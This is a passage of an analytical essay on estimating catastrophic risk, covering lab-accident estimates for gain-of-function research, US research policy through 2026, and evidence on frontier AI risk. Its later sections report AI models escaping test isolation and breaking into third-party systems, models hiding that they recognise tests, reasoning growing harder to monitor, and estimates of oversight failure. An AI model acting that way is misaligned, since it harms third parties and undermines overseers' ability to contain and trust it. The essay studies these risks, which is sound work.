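In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk from the accident record. They started with American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. These laboratories had reported four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year.

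They then needed the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. Published models put it anywhere between 5% and 60%. Multiplying gives

0.2% × 5% = 0.01%

0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

as the range for the chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. At those rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a chance of roughly 1% to 10% of starting one. A different set of records, from the government's own infectious disease laboratories, showed about one infection a year for every 100 full-time workers. Using it raised the range to between 0.05% and 0.6% per worker per year.

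Lipsitch and Inglesby put the deaths in such a pandemic at between 2 million and 1.4 billion. The lower figure is in the range of the 1968 influenza pandemic. The higher assumes that a third of the seven billion people then alive catch a virus that kills 60% of them. Their expected loss was between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Both figures assume the higher probability of 0.1%; with the lower probability, the low end falls to 200. Even 200 is more than Kent's figure of 120 deaths for ten years of running RHIC, and Kent's figure was an upper bound, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's is an estimate.

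Fouchier replied in 2015 that work like his would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is 3 million to 33 million times higher.

Both figures estimate the chance of a pandemic of any severity, so the number of deaths doesn't affect the gap between them. Disagreement about spread explains only a little of the gap, since the estimate changes by a factor of 12 across the published range. Chance variation in the infection count also explains little. With four observed infections, the 95% range for the true rate is about 0.05% to 0.5%.

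Nearly all the gap between the estimates comes from disagreement over whether the general infection record applies to one well-run laboratory, and how much its safeguards reduce the risk. Fouchier reasonably pointed out that the infections reported to the American programme came from bacteria and a fungus, not influenza, and that none of the infected workers passed one on. His own staff worked under stricter precautions than staff at many of the laboratories in the data. They had been vaccinated, antiviral drugs were available, and the laboratory had plans to isolate anyone exposed. He lowered the estimate to allow for these measures.

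Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that safeguards fail independently, which is the same weakness as in the calculation for the Mars capsule's three seals. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory has the general infection rate of 0.2% a year, and that antivirals and isolation each stop 99% of infections from spreading. If they fail independently, the annual chance that an infection gets past both is 0.2% × 0.01 × 0.01, or 2 × 10⁻⁷. Now suppose that one infection in ten follows an exposure nobody noticed, as the Singapore student's did. In those cases nobody takes the drugs or goes into isolation in time, so both safeguards fail together. The chance is then at least 0.2% × 0.1, or 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is a thousand times higher.

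A clean record could not have confirmed Fouchier's figure of 3 × 10⁻¹¹ either, because that would take about 100 billion laboratory-years. None of the 2,044 laboratory-years produced a pandemic, but by the rule of three this only gives an upper bound of 0.15% per laboratory-year, which is above Lipsitch and Inglesby's whole range. So small an estimate also rises sharply under Ord and colleagues' formula, which allows for the chance that the argument behind an estimate is wrong. If there is one chance in a thousand that Fouchier's reasoning is flawed, and the risk in that case is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, the combined risk is about 10⁻⁷ a year, or 3,000 times what he reported.

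Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is easier to defend as an order of magnitude for laboratories in general than as a figure for any one laboratory. Its weakest input is the lethality of a hypothetical virus, which accounts for the entire 700-fold range, from 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risks and benefits. Its report ran to more than 1,000 pages, with a draft in late 2015 and a final version in 2016. The analysts concluded that data on human error in biological laboratories were too poor to predict how often accidents would cause infections. They mostly compared altered viruses with unaltered ones instead. If p is the chance of an infection, s the chance that it spreads and d the number of deaths if it does, the comparison is

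(p × s₁ × d₁) ÷ (p × s₀ × d₀) = (s₁ × d₁) ÷ (s₀ × d₀)

where 1 marks the altered virus and 0 the original. The infection rate p cancels out, and p was the input that Fouchier and his critics could not agree on.

Gryphon found that some alterations would add little to the danger of a natural strain, while others, such as making a coronavirus more transmissible, could add a lot. These comparisons help officials decide which experiments need extra review, but not whether any of them is safe enough, because the risk from the natural strain is itself unknown.

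### From a pause to a review that hardly anyone faced

The United States first used federal funding to restrict gain-of-function research in 2014, after a series of accidents that did not involve enhanced viruses. Workers at a federal laboratory in Atlanta may have been exposed to live anthrax. Another laboratory on the same campus sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. That October, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked everyone else doing such work to stop voluntarily.

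The pause lasted three years, as the virologist and critic Wain-Hobson recalls in *Sun goes down on dangerous Gain of Folly research*. NIH lifted it in December 2017, once the health department had a system for reviewing proposals. Under that system, a departmental committee weighed the risks and benefits of work expected to enhance a "potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people.

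Very little research met both conditions. By January 2023, officials had sent only three lines of research for the extra review, all on influenza, according to the public radio station WFDD (2023). Lyric Jorgenson, an NIH official, told the station that only a small amount of research was at issue. She may be right, but the small number could also mean that the conditions missed some dangerous research. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the government's biosecurity advisers wanted to drop the emphasis on high fatality rates, because COVID-19 devastated the world despite its low fatality rate. The advisers were also discussing software that might find ways to make a pathogen spread faster.

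Some of the experts who objected to the advisers' proposals still accepted oversight. Gronvall argued in *Let the Experts Shape U.S. Biotech Regulations* that the rules as drafted would badly damage the country's ability to prevent and treat infectious disease. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Gronvall was "cautiously optimistic" about the revised policy the White House issued in May 2024. It covered more than the 2017 framework, adding extinct pathogens and threats to crops and livestock. Lipsitch and Inglesby, who were on the other side of the argument, wrote with Anita Cicero that they thought the policy would go a long way towards better oversight, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (2024).

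The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and COGR, an association of research institutions, was urging its members to prepare. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing officials to replace the policy.

The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It suspended funding for the rest until a new policy, due within 120 days, was ready. NIH's notice to scientists, which the University of Maine summarised, also distinguished between foreign projects to be terminated and others to be suspended. In July 2025 NIH announced that it was suspending funding for 40 experiments, as Reason (2025) reported. Officials had identified three lines of research under the old framework in about five years. The science had not changed that much, so most of the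 increase must have come from the change in definition and from how thoroughly officials searched.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and longtime critic of the research, called the order a "major step", while other critics were disappointed that it didn't ban the work outright. Lipsitch gave it cautious support. Several other experts thought the wording was so vague that it could stop low-risk studies with high potential benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

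### The policy of July 2026

The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and officials released it on 28 July. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines in two parts. The research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes, in plainer words, are:

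1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules;
2. weakening useful immunity to the agent or the protection a vaccine gives;
3. making it resist drugs or other measures, or helping it evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
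6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or reviving an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

Serious enough consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system working properly. Harm to farming, the economy or the environment can also count.

A second category, "potential" dangerous research, covers work that could produce one of these outcomes. The government may still fund it after a review meant to ensure that the project never becomes the prohibited kind.

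The scientist in charge of a project first has to decide, in writing, whether the work falls into either category. If it might, a committee of at least five people at the scientist's institution helps to assess the risks and benefits. The funding agency checks the scientist's decision. If the agency is considering funding potentially dangerous work, it sends the proposal to a single national review body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest. That body should respond within 90 days, or 30 in an emergency or an urgent national security case. It can also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered.

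The review body only makes a recommendation. The agency that wants to fund the research makes the final decision, and the agencies set up the review body. This arrangement is more independent than the one at CERN, where most of the reviewers worked for the laboratory, but the term "independent third-party review" overstates its independence.

The penalties are heavier than under the earlier rules. An institution that breaks the policy can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for life sciences grants for up to five years. The government can treat one scientist's violation as a violation by their employer. Scientists who find that their work may have become dangerous must stop at once and notify the authorities within 24 hours, and they can be punished for failing to recognise the change. Grant agreements must state that compliance affects the government's decision to pay, which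 ties the policy to the False Claims Act. Under that law, the government can recover three times its losses, and whistleblowers can sue on its behalf for a share of the money.

The policy is less strict about AI. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even if that work designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. A White House group will monitor developments where AI and biology meet. This boundary makes sense for a policy about laboratory experiments, since a design can't infect anyone until somebody builds it. But a design can be copied, and the person who builds it may not have a grant that could be withdrawn.

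Other rules are supposed to control purchases of synthetic DNA. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signers of a letter asking Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, Nextgov reported. NIH has since told the researchers it funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, starting in July 2027, according to Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*. That requirement applies only to researchers with federal funding.

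The new system was due to start in November 2026. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance, although another passage in the policy gives them 180. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. In late November, Harvard Medical School's list still showed no NIH guidance on the policy, and the suspended research remained on hold.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the suspension will end once the guidance and the review body exist. The 2014 pause ended in much the same way, on the completion of a procedure. The lunar quarantine, by contrast, ended when the samples and crews gave officials reason to think the danger was small. Nobody specified what finding about accidents or the viruses would show that gain-of-function experiments could safely resume.

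### Method, pathogen or outcome

None of the American rules has defined which experiments it covers in a way that satisfies both virologists and their critics.

A definition based on method is the broadest. Taken literally, "gain of function" includes giving a harmless bacterium the ability to make insulin, as drug companies have done for decades. The difference between the ordinary and official meanings has caused much bitterness. After 2020, members of Congress asked whether NIH had paid for gain-of-function research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. NIH's leaders said it had not, relying on the narrow definition in the 2017 framework. In 2024 the agency's deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, told Congress that it had, in the generic sense of the term. NIH also says the viruses in those experiments were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have become it.

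A list of pathogens is much clearer. A 2012 policy named 15 agents, and scientists could check whether theirs was among them. But a list can only include pathogens that people already know about. The virus that causes COVID-19 was on no list in 2019 because nobody had identified it. A list can also cover harmless work on a dangerous organism.

The 2026 policy now defines the research it covers by its possible outcomes. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as replacing a limited list with an approach based on consequences. This approach is closest to what people fear, and it can cover pathogens that haven't been discovered yet. It would probably have covered the Rotterdam and Wisconsin studies, since both groups were trying to obtain a virus that could pass between mammals. The policy includes research that seeks one of the specified outcomes,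 however unlikely it is to succeed. The test is harder to apply to experiments with another purpose. Scientists must then judge beforehand how likely a dangerous result is, and they often do an experiment because they can't predict what will happen.

Ordinary research can also meet one of the seven outcomes. For example, a study of how a bacterium becomes resistant to an antibiotic can fall under the third. Whether the study is prohibited depends on how likely the result is and how bad the consequences could be, but the policy gives no figure for either. "Potential" research has a "non-trivial likelihood" of producing one of the outcomes, and prohibited research has a "substantial risk" of it. One careful committee could draw the line between those phrases at 5% and another at 50%. The European limit on releases from Mars samples may be a convention, but because it is numerical, engineers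 would interpret it the same way.

A footnote to the definition calls for officials to weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and treatments against its possible harm to society. Weighing benefits is sensible when deciding whether to fund a project, but here it means that a project's promise may affect whether officials call it dangerous. This blurs Kent's distinction between a justified risk and a negligible one.

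### What a funder can't stop

Every American rule in this sequence has worked mainly through federal funding. The rules therefore strongly constrain universities that depend on federal grants, since few could survive five years without that money. They have much less effect on private companies or foundations that pay for their own experiments.

The 2026 policy extends this power about as far as it can go. An institution that takes any federal money for life sciences must check all its life-sciences research, whoever funds it, and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous work each year. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures, though the policy suggests that refusing might count against them if they later apply for funding. The U.S. Government admits in the first footnote that stopping this research at all American organisations would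 need further action by Congress. A working group will consider rules for privately funded research.

Private laboratories, however their work is funded, are still subject to a separate statutory programme that controls who may possess certain dangerous pathogens. The programme covers only the pathogens on its list, so it can miss dangerous ones that haven't been added.

Foreign research is harder for the United States to control. Under the new policy, it no longer funds this work at laboratories in China, but they can continue with Chinese money, and American officials then lose the conditions and reports that came with the grants. Ending the funding still makes sense if those conditions were doing little good or if the work depended on the money. It doesn't stop a laboratory that never needed American money, and a pandemic that began there would still reach Americans.

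Other governments can use their own laws, as the Netherlands did in 2012, when it required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing the H5N1 paper. The requirement applied regardless of who had paid for the experiment, but only after the virus existed, and it was meant to stop weapons from spreading, not to prevent laboratory accidents.

### Safety against preparedness

Supporters of the 2026 policy say that some experiments are too dangerous to do at all. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives and stressed the enforcement behind it. HHS's *Joint Statement on the United States Government Policy* (2026) says more broadly that scientific progress must never come at the expense of public safety. ASPR, HHS's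 preparedness office, defends the policy on practical grounds. Its web page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the policy as one clear standard in place of several complex and subjective ones.

Microbiologists dispute the word "clear". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but says that the definitions are broad, the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous work is ambiguous, and the penalties are high. The combination is worse than any one of these problems alone, because a scientist who can't tell which side of the line a project is on, and whose university could lose all its funding over a mistake, will probably drop the project. The government would then have no proposal to review, and nobody would count the lost research as a harm of the policy.

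ASM's larger objection is that the policy will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, similarly argues in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026) that scientists most need to study the most threatening pathogens.

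The policy allows research on dangerous viruses and explicitly leaves room for vaccines and other medical countermeasures. Most of this research doesn't make a virus more dangerous, so the objection can only apply to the experiments that do. Critics of the policy can't say how many lives the H5N1 studies have saved, just as Lipsitch and Inglesby, on the other side, couldn't say how many deaths such work will cause. If the expected loss were 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year, an experiment would need to offer a substantial benefit that safer methods couldn't provide, whereas almost any benefit would be enough if Fouchier's much lower figure were right.

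Better training would help in either case, but it is not a full alternative to a ban, because it makes infections less likely without reducing the number of deaths in the worst case. If training cut infections by 90%, Lipsitch and Inglesby's range would fall to between 200 and 140,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, which few people would accept for an experiment with a modest benefit.

Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, told Infection Control Today that existing safeguards support safe science. Doran said that before adding another committee, the government should explain what gap it would fill and who would choose its members. Only three lines of research were reviewed under the 2017 framework, which is a fair answer to the first question. The second is a good question, since the agencies that fund the research will choose the members.

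More complete accident records would narrow the disagreement faster than another definition. NIH's existing biosafety rules require institutions to report significant accidents and illnesses, but cover only research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. In August 2026 the agency proposed extending them to unmodified microbes that cause disease in humans. Reportable incidents would include any suspected laboratory infection, any release that might endanger the community, and any incident at the two highest containment levels, even a possible exposure (NIH, 2026). This would help fill the gap that Gryphon found ten years earlier. The proposal was still under consideration in late November and, like the ban, would apply only to institutions that receive NIH funding.

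## What evidence there is about severe risks from frontier AI

Both sides of the gain-of-function dispute fear a pandemic, while fears about frontier AI are more varied. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems.

Two of the events feared from frontier AI are similar in scale to those feared in the older cases. In mass-casualty misuse, somebody uses a model to help kill a very large number of people, perhaps with a biological weapon. In a loss of control, an AI system does large-scale harm that its operators don't want and can't stop. A pandemic started with a model's help would spread like any other, so past pandemics show how bad it could be, and the main uncertainty is how much the model would help. There is no past case of a loss of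 control to learn from.

### No tested theory of conduct

Engineers make a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters, until its outputs score well on training tasks. They can read every parameter, repeat every step of the arithmetic, and predict fairly well how the model's average error will fall as they add data and computing power. But they can't use any of this to predict what the model will do when, for example, a task is too hard to solve honestly and cheating would work. The Brookhaven reviewers had equations that physicists had tested for decades, while nobody has an equivalent for how a trained model will behave.

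Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a team that long aimed to understand those workings completely, by splitting a model into parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this proved difficult, and that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and six others.

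A full account of how frontier models work may be far off, judging by work on very small models. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes models that the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest model its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but failed.

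Hilton uses "understand" to mean working out how accurate a model will be from its structure, without running it on examples. Such a method would be very useful for unobserved hazards, because it might reveal a rare failure that no practical number of trials would catch. Theory can't yet do better than random sampling even for the 432-parameter model, where Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough just to match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computing.

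Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most of the individual neurons, a network's basic units, in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is far from enough to predict what billions of them will do together in a new situation.

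A more abstract argument, which Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom helped develop, is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both make success more likely. This at least describes a mechanism, as the German constitutional court required of the LHC's critic. But it doesn't predict whether training will produce a model that pursues goals so single-mindedly, or how often such a model would act on those reasons. Physicists could list four conditions for a dangerous strangelet and give reasons to doubt each one, but nobody can yet do the same for a loss of control.

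### Is there anything like a cosmic ray?

Cosmic rays were good evidence about collider safety because there were many of them, some had more energy than the collider would produce, and astronomers could check their effects on distant stars.

People have had billions of conversations with earlier AI models without a catastrophe. But each new frontier model is more capable than the ones before it, and the fear is about what greater capability makes possible. Physicists reviewing collider safety could point to cosmic rays more energetic than the collider's beams, while AI developers have no comparable record for models as capable as the next one. Developers also keep giving models more freedom to act, so a safe record in answering questions is poor evidence about a model that runs programs on the internet for days.

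Companies and governments are another possible comparison. They pursue their own goals, can do far more than any individual and are often hard to control, yet humanity has survived thousands of years of them. But they are made of people, who need food and a habitable planet and sometimes refuse orders. They also can't copy themselves in minutes. Even so, some governments have killed millions of their own citizens. The historical record also has survivorship bias, because nobody would be left to record an institution that killed everyone.

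People who fear a loss of control sometimes cite a natural experiment that points the other way. Humans became more capable than other apes, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. This is also a poor match for AI, because people build and train AI systems and can test them before release, while gorillas had no such role in the development of humans.

History is a more useful guide to misuse, because skilled people have long been able to attempt mass murder. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the 1990s failed. It then killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Its failures with biological weapons suggest that knowledge alone is not enough to use them successfully. However, there have been few attempts like this to learn from, and AI could increase the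 number of people able to make one.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Researchers can test directly how much AI helps a beginner. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to have access to the internet only, and 77 to have access to both the internet and the best AI models of summer 2025, with the companies' biological safety filters switched off. Neither group received training, and the people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

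Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily have produced a difference this small.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were signs that AI helped a little. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without it. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

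In tests on a computer, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions for which expert scores existed. The results probably differ because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

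The laboratory trial is better evidence about what a novice could do in 2025, but it is now dated. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, since the models and people's skill at using them keep improving. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project.

Like Gryphon's comparison of altered and natural viruses, the trial measures a ratio. Let b be the probability that novices without AI would carry out a successful attack in a given year, and r the factor by which AI multiplies it. The risk that AI adds is

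(r − 1) × b

If the ratio for one task applied to a whole attack, AI would increase the existing risk, b, by 40% on the central estimate and by 162% at the top of the range. Nobody knows b, so the trial can't be used to calculate an expected loss, but it can show whether AI changes the risk by a large or small proportion.

### Measuring what models can do

If a model lacks an ability needed to cause a particular disaster, it can't cause that disaster, however it would behave. The European limit on releases from Mars samples similarly lets engineers bound the risk without knowing anything about Martian life. Showing that a model lacks such an ability is probably the strongest safety argument available for weaker models, but it stops working as models improve.

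METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by the task length at which they succeed half the time. It sets each task's length by timing skilled people, and the tasks are mostly in software. In March 2025 the result was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months.

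They also report that capabilities are getting harder to measure. One difficulty is that timing a person on a 27-hour task means paying a skilled person for 27 hours, and usually more than one. If the trend continued for another year, the figure would rise about tenfold to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that METR has added tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original set.

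Another difficulty is that important work often has no answer a computer can check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses are somewhat reassuring, because a model that lacks judgment should find it harder to carry out a long plan against opposition. But these results depend on a few experts' judgment and cover only public models. Companies test more capable models internally before anyone outside sees them.

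Outsiders sometimes get to examine what happens inside an AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose which conclusions depended on redacted evidence. METR had more access than any outsider had at most AI companies a few years ago, but readers can't check its conclusions the way Kent checked the collider papers, because they can't redo calculations that depend on the redacted evidence.

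### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a Moon rock, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. Its training data include descriptions of AI tests, and artificial scenarios often look artificial.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report cases where Claude Opus 4.6 had registered that it was being tested but had not mentioned it. They trained one copy of a model to translate internal activity into text and another to reconstruct the activity from that text alone, so the text had to carry real information. They applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and confirmed the finding with other methods.

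Recognition can make a clean test record nearly worthless. Suppose a model passes n independent tests, but recognises a fraction t of them and always behaves well in those. Only n × (1 − t) tests are then informative, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of

3 ÷ (n × (1 − t))

on its rate of misconduct when it doesn't recognise a test. With 3,000 clean tests and no recognition, the bound is 0.1%. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the bound rises to 1%, and if it recognises all of them, there is no bound at all. Evaluators rarely know t.

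They can try to estimate it by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The incidents of 2026

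In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had got past the controls isolating them from the internet, then broken into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says in its technical report that the intrusion was unintended and that the models were trying to solve a cybersecurity test. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

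Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. That search covered about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did. The second covered about 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

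Claude had internet access because an outside partner had misconfigured its test environment, not because it had broken out. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, stresses that no model had decided to break out. The misconfiguration explains the access but not everything the models did with it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes what happened to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

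The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise, again with safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Confusion about a simulation can't explain this case.

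Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35%. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of about 25 million, much like the gap between Fouchier's estimate and Lipsitch and Inglesby's, and for a similar reason. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model had little or no opportunity to attack a real system, whereas models in the institute's exercise had both the opportunity and a reason to use it. The first rate is more relevant if developers plan to give capable models hard tasks and open internet access. But the exercise was unusual, and ordinary users get models with safeguards on. OpenAI expects that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the Hugging Face intrusion.

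Newer Claude models behaved better in follow-up tests, but this may not mean the problem is fixed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

These incidents are precursors in the sense used in aviation, because they share some steps with a loss of control. Models pursued a goal in ways their operators had not approved, accessed systems without permission and, in OpenAI's case, defeated the barriers meant to contain them. There were also earlier warnings, as there were before the collision over the Potomac. OpenAI records that, before the intrusion into Hugging Face, its models had communicated with each other through an internal system in unexpected ways in May and had compromised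 that system in early July, causing an outage.

A sceptic could reply that these incidents were ordinary security failures, and OpenAI first saw the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security issue. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI now attributes the intrusion to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The two explanations are compatible, because a better barrier would have prevented the harm and a model that kept to the limits of its task would not have tested the barrier.

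Loss of control is still an unobserved hazard, because nobody has recorded a catastrophe of this kind, but its early steps have now been observed. This makes AI most similar to gain-of-function research, where analysts can count infections but have to guess how often one would start a pandemic. The steps not yet observed for AI are large. None of these models is known to have kept control of anything for long against determined opposition, or to have caused mass harm, and there are no data on how often a break-in would lead to either.

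The count of early steps is also incomplete. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and the public knows only about incidents that somebody noticed and chose to disclose.

### Putting a probability on it

In 2025 Max Tegmark, who had earlier helped repair the vacuum-decay argument, proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a highly advanced AI. He and his coauthors Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni published the calculation behind the proposal in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025).

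They treated oversight as a contest between a weaker AI and a stronger one that it supervises, and rated both on the Elo scale used for chess players. If the gap between two players is D points, the weaker player's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

which is one in 11, or about 9%, for a gap of 400. They then had language models play four games that resemble oversight, including a debate and a search for malicious code, and measured how performance in each game depended on general ability. Finally, they calculated whether supervision in stages would help, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. For a total gap of 400 points, supervision succeeded 51.7% of the time in the debate game but between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other three. Larger gaps made it less likely to succeed. Tegmark's own estimate of the Compton constant was over 90%.

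The calculation is useful because others can repeat it and dispute its assumptions. But the chance of failure ranges from 48% to 91% depending on the game, and nobody has shown that any of the games predicts what would happen in a real company with human staff and several safeguards. A supervisor's failure in one game also doesn't amount to losing control of the world. The 1946 bomb report used assumptions that exaggerated the danger and still found a margin of safety, so any error was likely to be on the safe side. This calculation has no such margin to support a finding of either safety or danger.

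Ord and colleagues' formula, which raised the tiny risk estimates for colliders, lowers this one. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the games are a good guide and the risk is then 90%, and that otherwise it is 2%. The combined risk is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 ≈ 11%

Most of that still comes from the calculation, so the answer depends heavily on how far one trusts the games.

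Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, which Ezra Karger and colleagues described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records on ordinary questions. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates moved hardly any closer.

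Even the lowest of these figures, a 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people, implies about 30 million expected deaths, more than 20 times the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for a laboratory-year. If the forecasters had overestimated the risk a thousandfold, the expected toll would still be about 30,000 deaths.

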